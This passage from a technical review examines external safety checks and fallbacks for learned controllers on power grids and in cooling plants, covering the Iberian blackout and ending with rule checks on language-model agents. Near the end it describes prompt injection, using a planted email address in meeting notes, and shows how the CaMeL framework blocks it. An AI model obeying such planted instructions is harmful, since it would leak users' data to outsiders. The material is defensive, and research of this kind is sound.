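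De Jong and colleagues first let the network act alone. Next they added a check that simulated each proposed action and replaced bad ones with no action. Finally they let one of the rule-based controllers take over when the grid was overloaded. The table gives the percentage of days on which each arrangement failed. In the last column, an opponent disabled a random line for four hours twice a day.

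| Controller | Failed days, no outages (%) | Failed days, random outages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 40.20 | 53.43 |
| Greedy rule alone | 0.27 | 18.21 |
| N-1 rule alone | 0.00 | 7.61 |
| Network alone | 3.73 | 13.67 |
| Network and check, doing nothing as fallback | 1.05 | 10.38 |
| Network and check, greedy fallback | 0.15 | 6.24 |
| Network and check, N-1 fallback | 0.03 | 4.83 |

Without outages, the check prevented almost three-quarters of the network's failures, even though its only fallback was to do nothing. Most of the failures came from occasional bad proposals, so blocking those was enough. With random outages, the same check prevented only a quarter of the failures. Replacing the do-nothing fallback with the greedy rule then prevented 40 per cent of the remaining failures.

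The results also allow both tests that could refute the third lesson. Under random outages, the network with the N-1 fallback failed on 4.83 per cent of days. Removing the check and fallback nearly tripled the failures, while removing the network and keeping the N-1 rule increased them by about 60 per cent. With the greedy fallback, removing the network had the larger effect, nearly tripling the failures, while removing the check and fallback doubled them.

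So the fallback provides much of the safety, but how much depends on its quality, and a learned policy can make up for a mediocre fallback. During an outage, the greedy rule replaced the N-1 rule, so even the better fallback was greedy part of the time. Without outages, the network made the system faster but no safer. The N-1 rule alone never failed, but it took 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 0.09 seconds for the combination.

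Surprisingly, the network improved on the two rules it was trained to copy. De Jong and colleagues suspect that its bias against rare actions helps. An action that is best in only a few situations may be fragile, and the network tends to pick common actions that work in many. They did not test this explanation. Even if it is right, the network learned from the rules, so the experiment gives little evidence about what an agent trained from scratch by reinforcement learning would contribute.

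### Doing nothing after an outage

Doing nothing is always available as a fallback and needs no computation. It protects the grid from the agent's mistakes, but not from a storm. Suppose lightning takes out one of the three lines in the town's corridor while the corridor is carrying 180 megawatts, which leaves the other two at a loading of 1.125. If the policy proposes to open another line, the shield rejects the proposal and does nothing, so the overload remains and the cascade follows.

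A strict shield can even block actions that would reduce an overload. Suppose the policy proposes cutting the distant station's output by 10 megawatts, the most that ramping limits allow in one step, with the town's turbine making up the difference. The loading would fall from 1.125 to 1.06, and a second cut would bring it to 1. But the shield rejects the first cut because the predicted loading is still above 1, so the loading stays at 1.125. De Jong and colleagues' check avoids this mistake by rejecting a proposal only if the predicted loading is both above 1 and higher than the current loading.

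Malik's stress tests show the pattern expected from a do-nothing fallback. Malik compares a "flat" policy, which chooses grid actions directly, with a hierarchical design, in which a high-level policy chooses a goal for the network's layout and a lower layer checks and carries out the action. Malik forced a line out of service on the 14-substation grid but not on the larger grid, where the controllers ran without retraining. The table gives averages over episodes of at most 200 steps.

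| Grid and controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, flat | 50 | 1.21 | – |
| 14 substations, flat with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| 14 substations, hierarchical with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid, flat | 200 | 0.88 | – |
| Larger grid, shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Larger grid, hierarchical | 200 | 0.98 | – |
| Larger grid, hierarchical with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

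After the outage, the shield tripled the flat policy's survival but did not keep the lines within their limits, and loading peaked at 1.14. According to the appendix, the shield rejects any action with a predicted loading above 0.98 and does nothing instead, but in the main text it searches for the nearest safe action. The peak fits the appendix better, although a search that found no safe action would have the same result.

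The overloads may have come from the flat policy's later actions, which probably used up the grid's margin, rather than from the outage itself. If all three controllers faced the same outages, as Malik's protocol implies, the hierarchical system's peak of 0.85 suggests that the grid could usually lose the line without exceeding a limit. The shield checks only one step ahead, so it could approve a switch that became unsafe once demand rose, and the fallback would then be unable to correct it.

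Malik credits the hierarchical design with the better result, but the policy may have done well by mostly doing nothing. The appendix lists only two kinds of action, doing nothing and disconnecting a line. A policy that rarely disconnected a line would trigger few vetoes and might well last 200 steps. Zetto and colleagues' do-nothing controller averaged 847 steps on a grid of the same size, though without a forced outage. Malik does not report results for a do-nothing controller, so we can't tell from the tests whether the policy planned well or just rarely acted.

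On the larger grid, all four variants lasted the full 200 steps, and the unshielded flat policy's peak loading was practically the same as the complete system's. These results contradict Malik's conclusion that flat reinforcement learning is insufficient and that neither the hierarchy nor the shield is enough alone. In the discussion, Malik still describes flat policies as breaking limits or failing early on both grids.

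Malik's study is weak evidence. Its stress tests cover 20 episodes per controller, and its other tests use five by default. Malik describes the larger grid as having 118 buses, but its 59 lines match the 36-substation grid in RL2Grid. The preprint still contains an instruction to replace two of its figures with charts from an earlier draft. De Jong and colleagues' experiment is much better evidence that a do-nothing fallback is inadequate after an outage.

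### Handing over to a person

A controller that runs out of good options could call a human operator. RTE's 2021 competition tested whether agents could recognise such moments. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) explains that the organisers did not expect grid companies to deploy fully autonomous agents any time soon, so they wanted an assistant that warns the operator when its own actions may not be enough.

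Each alarm had to identify one of three regions of the grid and used one unit of an "attention budget". The budget held at most three units and recovered by 1.5 units a day, so an agent could not avoid penalties by raising the alarm constantly. An alarm earned the most if it came 35 minutes before a blackout, and nothing if it came less than ten minutes or more than an hour before. Naming the wrong region reduced the reward by a third. A blackout without a valid alarm lost the agent 200 points, whereas a week without a blackout earned it 100. Alarms made up 30 per cent of the final score.

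The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 test weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. In the winner's other three failures, its best-timed alarm came ten minutes before the blackout, too late to earn any points. Missed alarms often followed an attack on a major high-voltage line, which left little time to react.

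The winner used a learned model to search for sequences of up to four actions, simulated the best candidates, and raised an alarm only if none would relieve the overload. The runner-up reacted more readily to any overload and spent 10 per cent of its time with less than one unit of its attention budget left, compared with 1.5 per cent for the winner. Some well-timed alarms were partly luck. In two of the weeks that neither agent completed, each gave its last alarm at about the right time only because it then ran out of budget. With more budget, it would probably have sent another alarm closer to the blackout.

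In a separate experiment, the organisers attached a simple alarm rule to two controllers. The rule raised an alarm if one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave a valid alarm in 14 of 24 scenarios with a controller that did nothing, but in only 10 with one that simulated and took corrective actions. An overload after an outage nearly always leads to failure if nobody acts, but an active controller can often fix it, so the rule wasted attention on problems the controller went on to solve. Adding simulated line losses to the rule raised the totals to 21 and 13. Marot and colleagues think a learned alarm could do better for active controllers, but leave this to future work.

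A more capable controller is therefore harder to supervise with a simple alarm, because its remaining failures don't look like ordinary trouble. The operator also has too little time to respond once a line is overloaded. In the simulator the line disconnects after about 15 minutes, but the operator ideally needs 35 to study the problem, so either the alarm has to come before the overload or an automatic fallback has to hold the grid in the meantime.

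No human operators took part in the competition. It modeled human attention as a number that fell with every alarm, and the simulated operator never intervened. The results therefore show how well agents predicted their own failures, but not whether a person who received the alarm could have saved the grid.

### What veto counts measure

Malik treats a low number of vetoes as a sign that the policy has internalised safe behaviour. This measure is convenient because any external check can log its interventions, but the log records only how often the policy and the check disagreed in the situations the policy happened to encounter.

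Few vetoes can mean that the policy makes good proposals, that it hardly acts, or that the check is too lenient. If the check's line limits are set too high, as in one of Rafy's experiments, it issues fewer vetoes because it approves more unsafe actions. The count also depends on how a veto is defined. Malik also tested a stricter filter with the hierarchical policy on the 14-substation grid and recorded no vetoes. A stricter filter would normally reject more proposals, so the zero may reflect how the software counts vetoes.

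A high veto count is just as ambiguous. A policy that proposes the same forbidden switch every five minutes for two hours produces 24 vetoes from one mistake, about as many as the 23.6 per episode that Malik's shielded policy averaged. A cautious check also rejects actions that would have turned out well, as the microgrid's check did when it assumed the worst possible weather. Veto counts also omit unsafe actions that the check let through. Malik's shielded policy still reached a peak loading of 1.14 despite its vetoes.

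The number of vetoes also doesn't show how many accidents the check prevented. On Malik's larger grid, the shield overrode the hierarchical policy 12.4 times per episode, but the same policy lasted all 200 steps without the shield. The vetoes may have lowered the peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87, but they prevented no blackouts within the test period.

Veto counts are more useful for tracking one controller over time. If vetoes rise from two a day to twenty after engineers rebuild a substation, either the policy or the check's model probably no longer fits the grid. The count also indicates how often the fallback has to act, and therefore how thoroughly engineers should test it.

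To estimate how many accidents a check prevents, researchers can run the same simulated episode twice, once with a particular veto and once without it. A veto prevented a blackout if the grid collapses only in the second run. They also need to examine a sample of approved actions, since the check may have wrongly approved some of them. Nobody can let a rejected action go ahead on a live grid to see what happens, so the estimate has to come from a model. If the check uses the same model, the estimate will repeat the check's errors.

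## What operating experience shows

Operating records from a live grid are free of a simulator's errors, so they could resolve questions that simulated trials leave open. Very few of these records concern reinforcement learning, and none of the systems described below is a reinforcement-learning agent that switches lines on a live transmission grid. The nearest examples are a Swiss program that forecasts imbalances and orders reserve power, and controllers that run the cooling of large buildings. Far more evidence exists about models and fallbacks, because regulators investigate large disturbances regardless of the type of controller.

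### An autopilot for reserve power

Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, has to correct any difference between generation and consumption. To do this, it pays power plants and other providers to raise or lower their output. The fast automatic reserve follows a signal that Swissgrid sends every second and has to reach full power within five minutes. Slower reserves cost less on average but need notice, so Swissgrid saves money if it orders them before the imbalance occurs.

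A program called the Optimizer Autopilot now places most of these orders. Swissgrid's data scientists explained at the *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025) that a machine-learning model trained on two years of data forecasts the imbalance, and a conventional economic optimisation then picks the cheapest mix of reserves to cover it. The system is not reinforcement learning, because the model only makes forecasts and nothing in the system learns a policy by trial and error.

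The program began in May 2024 as an advisory tool, but operators rarely used it. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, Swissgrid's own account from February 2026, describes their scepticism and the time the tool took to use. Interns came into the control room to help increase its use. In spring 2025 Swissgrid let the program activate reserves by itself, and by November it was placing 96 per cent of activations. Swissgrid reported that the average forecast error had fallen from 81 megawatts under human operators to 51, and projected that annual costs would fall from €256 million to €198 million.

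These figures measure average performance, and the cost figure is a projection. They are weak evidence about safety, which depends more on the worst errors than on the average. In the first half of 2025, the largest Swiss imbalance was almost 960 megawatts, and Swissgrid did not report how well the model forecast such extremes.

The fast reserve limits the harm that a bad forecast can do. If the autopilot forecasts a shortage of 300 megawatts and the true shortage is 350, the fast reserve automatically supplies the missing 50 without needing a forecast. The autopilot also keeps more of this reserve free. Under its control, use of the fast reserve fell by 28 per cent and use of the slower reserves rose by 26 per cent. Counter-activations, in which Swissgrid orders reserves in the opposite direction to undo an earlier order, rose by about 10 per cent. Swissgrid accepts these because the strategy,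 though riskier, is cheaper.

The autopilot's other constraints are less clear. It can only accept offers that providers have made, and Swissgrid's market rules limit each offer of the slower reserve to between 5 and 100 megawatts for 15 minutes. Steiner says operators keep an overview and regularly check the results, but gives no numerical limit on what the autopilot may order and no procedure for taking over from it.

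In January 2026 Swissgrid changed its prices, and its data scientists expected the change to cause the autopilot "fundamental challenges". The new prices reward the companies that trade on the Swiss grid for deviating from their schedules when this reduces the overall imbalance. If the autopilot forecasts a shortage of 100 megawatts and orders 100, and a trading company responds to the price by adding another 60, the grid has a surplus of 60. The model was trained on two years of data under the old prices, so it could not have learned this reaction. Swissgrid planned to combine the model with a second one trained on recent data, and to add monitoring and joint training for operators. Steiner's account, published the month after the change, does not include results for the forecasts under the new prices.

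Learned agents that choose topology actions are at an earlier stage. The European project AI4REALNET is developing decision tools for power grids, railways and air traffic control, including reinforcement-learning agents for the grid. According to the project's report for the year to September 2025, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*, it tests these tools in simulators (Grid2Op for the power grid), and the tools give operators recommendations and show their likely effects. The evaluation plan has 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios, and it includes software that simulates failures and cyberattacks. One of the project's imitation-learning agents outperformed deep reinforcement learning. The project also studies full AI control, but so far it has produced simulated results, not operating experience.

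### Cooling data centres and other buildings

Google let an AI system control the cooling of several data centres years before Swissgrid automated its reserves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it worked. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect temperature and energy use, and the system chose the action that used the least energy within the safety limits. An earlier version had only recommended actions, which operators found laborious to carry out.

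The system had several layers of protection. It discarded actions whose effects it could not predict with confidence, and checked the rest against limits that the operators had set. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits. If the AI broke a limit anyway, the cooling switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also take over at any time and return the plant to its conventional rules. Google gave up some savings for safety by restricting the AI to a narrower range of settings. Energy savings still rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. Gamble and Gao do not report how often each layer intervened, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

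Researchers disagree about whether the controller in Google's data centres used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed, because the controller may have used a form of predictive control. But Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, call their own method reinforcement learning and describe its core algorithm as similar to Google's. The label matters less than the structure the two controllers share. Both use a learned model to predict what each action will do, then search for the best permitted action.

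Luo and colleagues, at DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, tested their controller on a university's cooling plant and on a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, control alternated daily between the AI and Trane's conventional rules. The AI used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. It had to respect 59 limits on its actions, such as the permitted range of a setting, and 24 limits on what sensors would later measure. The action limits always held, because the controller considered only actions that met them. For the measurements, it used several neural networks and kept an action only if

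$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average of their predictions, $\sigma$ is the spread between them, $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution and $u$ is the limit. Suppose the cooling water may not exceed 8 °C, and the networks predict 7.6 °C on average with a spread of 0.3. With $\alpha = 1$ the total is 7.9 and the action passes, while with $\alpha = 2$ it is 8.2 and the action fails. The margin widens when the networks disagree, but it does not help if they all make the same mistake.

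Luo and colleagues made the same mistake early in the project. The conventional rules had always used similar settings, so the historical data contained little information about the effects of other settings. The networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load, without using the controller's actions. Their predictions looked accurate on past data, but a check based on such a model would be useless because it would predict the same result for every action. The team found the fault by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. To correct it, they selected the networks' inputs by hand and trained only on data from days when the AI was in control, although the conventional rules had produced about ten times as much data.

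The limits also needed correction. Facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every rule in advance. Some of their rules conflicted, leaving the controller with no permitted action. Others forbade the AI from taking actions that the conventional controller took, and the team relaxed those rules. The economics survey notes that the AI hands control back to the conventional controller when no action is safe, so mistakes in the rules forced this handover even when the plant was running normally.

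A hand-written rule controlled when chillers switched on or off throughout. A chiller could not switch more than once in two hours, but the learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so its predictions could not show whether one fewer chiller would be enough. The same difficulty arises in the town's corridor when an opened line has to stay open for hours.

On average, the AI met the measurement limits about as reliably as the conventional controller. Both broke some of them, partly because the team had set certain limits too tight. Luo and colleagues could tolerate small violations because slightly warm water harms nobody. The trial is therefore good evidence that learned control can save energy on real equipment, but weak evidence that such a check could enforce a limit that must never be broken.

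### Generator models that did not match the generators

For a transmission grid, the model used for a check has to predict how power plants will respond to a disturbance. Solar farms, wind farms and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices whose software controls how they react when voltage or frequency departs from normal. *Verification of Models and Data with an IBR Focus*, from Texas RE, the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, points out that such a plant can disconnect because of a software setting, even when its equipment is under no physical strain. A model that contains the wrong setting can fail to predict the disconnection, even if its power-flow equations are correct.

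The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC, 2025) analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based plants unexpectedly reduced their output, by nearly 15,000 megawatts in total. Its investigations found that the models owners had supplied for planning studies contained systematic errors and did not reproduce how the affected plants behaved.

NERC then asked plant owners for their settings and compared these with the models on file for 150 plants. The table gives the percentage of cases where two records agreed. "Plant" is the setting the owner reported from the site, "owner's model" is the computer file the owner submitted, and "grid model" is the file used to simulate an entire interconnected grid.

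| Setting | Plant and owner's model | Owner's model and grid model | Plant and grid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to frequency | 87% | 84% | 87% |
| How far frequency must fall before it responds | 42% | 68% | 35% |
| Voltage at which its low-voltage response starts | 38% | 69% | 27% |
| Voltage at which its high-voltage response starts | 52% | 66% | 37% |

Records were usually consistent about whether a plant responds to frequency at all, but not about the thresholds. Model records matched each other more often than they matched the plant. When NERC compared the high-voltage threshold that owners typed into its form as model data with the one in their model files, 95 per cent matched. Comparing one model record with another can therefore create false confidence, because both may repeat the same wrong number.

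The percentages don't show how large the differences were or how much each would change a simulation. Some of the reported plant settings may be wrong, because many owners did not have the data readily available and some relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the form. A mismatch therefore shows only that at least one record is wrong.

A wrong threshold causes a different kind of error from the ones in most simulated trials. Suppose the town in the corridor example now has a solar farm that supplies 60 of its 180 megawatts. The other 120 arrive over two lines, each loaded to 0.75, since the third is open. In the check's model, the solar farm stays connected through a brief jump in voltage. In fact, its software disconnects it at once, so the corridor has to carry all 180 megawatts and the loading on both lines rises to 1.125. The model's predictions could have been perfect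 for months before the voltage jump, so a safety margin based on its past errors would have been close to zero.

Better models are possible but need more detail. Thant's *Lessons Learned from Reproducing a Voltage Oscillation Event in High-IBR Area* describes how NERC's engineers reproduced a real voltage oscillation by simulating the local grid and its inverters in fine electrical detail. The delay in the plants' own meters turned out to be critical. A model that includes such delays is probably too slow to test every action a controller proposes, but engineers could use it to find where a faster model fails.

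Regulators have treated the problem as urgent. In *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources* (2023), the US energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to submit new standards by November 2026 on subjects including data sharing and model validation. In May 2025 NERC issued an alert that, according to Certrec's *NERC Level 3 Alert*, required owners and planners to report back by August. NERC noted that the alert's recommended actions would be voluntary.

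### The Iberian blackout

NERC also found that about two-thirds of the protection settings in its survey did not use the full capability of the inverters, so plants may disconnect when they could safely stay connected. In Spain and Portugal, early disconnections contributed to the blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut power to more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators to investigate the blackout, and the panel published its final report in March 2026.

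The collapse was the first European blackout to begin with too much voltage. Grid voltage rises when equipment absorbs too little reactive power. Many Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output. A plant producing 100 megawatts might absorb 20 megavars (the unit of reactive power), but only 10 if its output fell to 50 megawatts, regardless of the voltage. A drop in output could therefore push the voltage up when the grid needed the plant to hold it down.

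The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed summary of the 472-page report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power and voltage oscillate in two episodes. Operators reduce exports and reconnect lines. |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb as large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW. |
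| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it. |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the system collapses. |

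To damp the oscillations, the operators cut exports and reconnected lines, following a protocol agreed between the Spanish and French grid companies. This worked, but it also left lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage closer to its upper limit. Voltages were still within the permitted range when the climb began. A check for oscillations alone would have passed every step.

There was little margin above that range. Spain at times allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so even when the grid was within its operating limit, a voltage rise of less than 1.2 per cent could lead to mass disconnection.

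Three kinds of fallback then failed in different ways. The first was the equipment that disconnects a plant to protect it from high voltage. Disconnecting is a safe default for the plant's owner, but each disconnection reduced the grid's absorption of reactive power, which raised the voltage further and set off the next disconnection. The panel found some thresholds set below the legal limits, and some plants that disconnected instantly when they should have waited for a brief spike to pass. However, the grid had so little margin that even correct settings could have spread the failure.

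The panel confirmed that automatic load shedding met its requirements, but it could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage. Load shedding disconnects customers when frequency falls, which is the right response to a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers also removes equipment that absorbs reactive power, and the panel's diagram of causes includes the loss of this absorption late in the cascade.

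As a last fallback, operators could manually connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. They had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down, and at 12:32 about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in service. They had no time to connect the rest, because barely 80 seconds passed between the start of the voltage rise and the loss of synchronism. RTE's alarm competition had assumed that a person ideally needs 35 minutes to respond.

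ENTSO-E lists no learned controller among the causes of the Iberian blackout, and no learned agent is known to have been involved. The controls that failed were fixed rules, device settings and switches that people operated by hand. In the panel's view, voltage control failed. Low inertia was not to blame. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism even with much more inertia.

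Whether a safety check catches a failure depends on how it defines a violation. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the official report, includes the panel's list of formal violations. Voltage in Spain exceeded 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds, but the European incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. The overvoltage that brought down two national grids therefore did not count as a violation. The scale is meant for classifying incidents afterwards, not for controlling the grid, but a check with the same time threshold would not have flagged the overvoltage before the blackout.

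### Failures with a common cause

Engineers often justify layers of protection by multiplying probabilities. Suppose a check and its fallback each fail on one day in 200. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day once in 40,000 days. Now suppose failures happen only when the grid is under severe stress, which is one day in 100, and that each layer then has an independent 50% chance of failing. Each layer still fails on one day in 200, but both fail together on one day in 400, a hundred times as often.

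High voltage was a common cause of failure in the Iberian blackout. It made plants disconnect at thresholds that grid operators could not have predicted from the rules, and load shedding could not address it. It also disconnected many small rooftop systems, which neither grid operators nor local network operators could observe. The blackout shows that models and fallbacks can fail together, but not how often they do, because investigators study the days when the grid collapsed and not the days when the same weaknesses did no harm.

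Smaller incidents would give a better estimate of the rate. The US research institute EPRI observed that Spain already had persistent problems with high voltage, including frequent disconnections of generators and customers. The panel recommended that grid companies investigate every unexpected disconnection in normal operation, which would reveal wrong settings before several of them caused trouble at the same time.

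Even a thorough investigation leaves some causes unexplained. When the panel published its first report in October 2025, it did not know why most of the plants in the last wave had disconnected, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. This is probably right, since it agrees with the measured sequence of events, but any such claim depends on a model of how the plants behave.

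The blackout is not evidence for or against learned control. A faster, learned controller might have connected the reactors in time, or it might have learned from years of uneventful data that 434 kilovolts was a safe operating voltage. The successful deployments don't establish whether learned control is safe either. Luo and colleagues' AI controlled two buildings for about 45 days each. Even if no serious incident occurred in those 90 days, the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk would be about 3.3 per cent a day, or 12 incidents a year.

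Running the two controllers on alternating days is still the best available way to measure whether learned control is an improvement, because both operate under similar weather and demand. Swissgrid could alternate its autopilot and its operators in the same way, with the automatic reserve correcting the errors of both. Comparing the autopilot's results with the operators' old record is much less informative since the price change of January 2026.

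## External rule checks on language-model agents

Unlike a grid controller, an agent built on a large language model can use almost any software. The model writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, such as "pay this invoice", and ordinary code carries it out. That code is a natural place for an external check because it can test the request first. These checks are the nearest available test of whether the grid's lessons apply to language-model agents. A few researchers have also used language models on the grid itself, where the equations stay the same and only the source of the proposed actions changes.

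### Language models that propose grid actions

In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to improve the training of a controller in Grid2Op. The controller stores each step it takes and later learns from the stored steps. Every 200 training steps, the program picks stored steps that earned a low reward and describes them to Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open language model. The description lists the overloaded lines, the voltages outside their range, the lines that can't be switched yet and the action that turned out badly. The model replies with an analysis and a replacement action, which lists line numbers and the substation section to connect each line to.

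A program discards the language model's reply if it isn't a valid action. Otherwise it runs the action in the simulator from the same starting state. The simulator calculates the resulting flows and voltages, so the language model doesn't have to predict them. The program then stores the new step beside the old one. In one example from the 118-substation grid, three lines along a corridor were at 143, 138 and 112 per cent of their limits, and the controller proposed moving a line elsewhere. The language model proposed moving the most overloaded line and another that was at 90 per cent. This action received a higher immediate reward in the simulator than the controller's, though Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the overloads disappeared.

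The table compares five ways of training the controller. The physics heuristic also replaces bad actions, but finds the replacements by simulating a short list of plausible corrections.

| Training method | Steps survived, 36 substations | Steps with an overload | Steps survived, 118 substations | Steps with an overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 518 | 2.49% | 92 | 1.03% |
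| Physics heuristic | 514 | 0.45% | 69 | 0.94% |
| Earlier language-model method | 619 | 1.38% | 190 | 0.85% |
| Earlier method with a safety penalty | 684 | 1.50% | 271 | 0.49% |
| Zhang and colleagues' full method | 1,028 | 0.82% | 357 | 0.42% |

The heuristic is the most useful comparison because the same simulator tests its suggestions and the language model's, so only the source of the suggestions differs. On the smaller grid, the heuristic had about half as many overloads as the language model, but also half the survival time. On the larger grid, the language model did better on both measures.

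There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The survival figure of 1,028 steps is higher than the 864 steps Zhang and colleagues say a test episode lasts, although their list of settings also mentions 2,016. There were only ten test episodes. A further comparison, with an uncontrolled grid, uses days from the weeks in which the trained controller did best.

The safety penalty is also puzzling. It applies when the predicted safety cost $Q_c$ exceeds a tolerated level $\epsilon_c$:

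$$\max(0,\; Q_c - \epsilon_c)$$

The network that predicts $Q_c$ can only output values between 0 and 1, and Zhang and colleagues set $\epsilon_c$ to 1. With those settings, the penalty is always zero. Either the paper misstates a setting, or the improvement came from something else, such as the extra training examples or the network layers the policy shares with the cost prediction.

The simulator tests some of the examples the controller learns from, but in the trials no external check tested the trained controller's own actions, and some overloads remained. The language model runs only during training, which it lengthened from five hours to 35.

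Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes the opposite arrangement, in which language models work alongside the operator but control no switches. They coordinate specialised agents, such as one that schedules generation and another that uses weather forecasts to simulate a hurricane and find equipment that might fail. Established engineering software does the calculations, and the system verifies the numbers before the operator sees them. Argonne tested the system on standard grid models with several language models and describes the results as consistently correct, but gives no error rates.

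A verified number can still be wrong for the operator's question if the language model gives the solver the wrong input. Suppose an operator wants to know whether the town's corridor could lose a line this evening, and the model runs the calculation with the afternoon's 150 megawatts instead of the evening's 180. The solver correctly returns a loading of 0.94 for the afternoon, but the evening's loading would be 1.125. GridMind's remaining protection is that the operator may notice the wrong input. Rafy's check goes further by testing each command before it runs.

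### From a written rule to a blocked action

Most software agents have no equivalent of power flow, but many of their limits don't need one. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a small language for writing such limits as rules. Each rule has a trigger, conditions and an enforcement. Suppose a company's policy is that its purchasing assistant needs a manager's approval for payments over €500. In this form the policy becomes:

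- Trigger: the agent calls the payment tool.
- Condition: the amount is more than €500.
- Enforcement: hold the payment until a manager confirms it.

The agent reads an invoice for €740 and writes a request that names the payment tool, the supplier and the amount. Before the tool runs, the checking program recognises the trigger, compares the amount with the €500 limit and holds the request, so nothing reaches the bank. If the manager declines, the program cancels the payment and notifies the agent. A payment of €320 would have gone through without being held. The check uses only the request, so its result doesn't depend on which model wrote the request or what reasoning preceded it.

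Even this rule requires decisions that the policy left open, such as whether the limit applies to each payment or to the day's total. A daily total needs a running sum, like the counter that Goodall and Belardinelli add to the state for limits that involve time. A payment in dollars needs an exchange rate, which is a very small model that can be wrong. At a true rate of €0.90 to the dollar, a payment of $560 comes to €504 and needs approval, but a check that uses an old rate of €0.88 calculates €493 and lets it pass. The remedy, as on a grid, is a safety margin. If the rate may be off by 5 per cent, a threshold of €475 catches every payment over €500.

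*AgentSpec* also allows weaker enforcement, such as having the model re-examine its proposed action. This may catch careless mistakes, but the rule is no longer an independent check, because the model that proposed the action also decides whether to proceed.

A program can test exactly whether an agent's action obeys a payment limit or a restriction on which folders it may write to. But a power line's loading is a consequence of an action, so checking it in advance requires a prediction. Luo and colleagues' cooling controller always kept within the limits on its actions but sometimes broke the limits on later measurements.

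A command line blurs this distinction, because "run this program" is a single action whose consequences depend on the program. No algorithm can determine for every possible program whether running it will delete a particular file. Designers therefore usually run the program in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it can reach only certain files and network services. They then don't need to predict what the program will do, but the sandbox's permissions are coarse.

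### Rules about where data came from

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits email also permits a plausible-looking email containing confidential data. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the CaMeL framework in 2025 to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a document or web page and a language model follows them as if they came from the user. CaMeL's rules are finer than a sandbox's and depend on where each piece of data came from.

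A model can also be trained to ignore such instructions, but *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) argues that training and defensive prompts offer no formal guarantee and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. The argument for external checks on a power grid is the same, except that the threat there is bad weather rather than a deliberate attacker.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the notes of Thursday's meeting to Anna. CaMeL handles the request in four steps.

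1. A "privileged" language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find the notes, look up Anna's address in the contacts, send the email.
2. If the program needs something extracted from the notes, a second, "quarantined" model reads them. It can't call any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its origin.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy, for instance that a recipient's address must come from the user or the contacts.

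Suppose an outsider has planted a line in the notes that gives a different address. The privileged model never reads the notes, so its program stays the same. If the planted address ended up in the recipient field anyway, its label would show that it came from the notes, and the interpreter would block the email.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL eliminated nearly all the prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, with comparable task performance. CaMeL should also protect against attacks outside the benchmark, because its policy depends on where data comes from, not how an attack is worded. Like the argument for the microgrid's look-ahead check, this one rests on assumptions: that the labels are correct, the policy covers every data flow that matters, and the interpreter has no bugs.

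The policy controls where data goes but doesn't check whether the data is true. If the outsider changes a sales figure in the notes instead of adding an address, Anna receives the false figure. The policy can also block a legitimate request. If a user asks the assistant to reply to the address printed on an invoice, the rule forbids that data flow even though the user wants it.

### How harmless blocks accumulate

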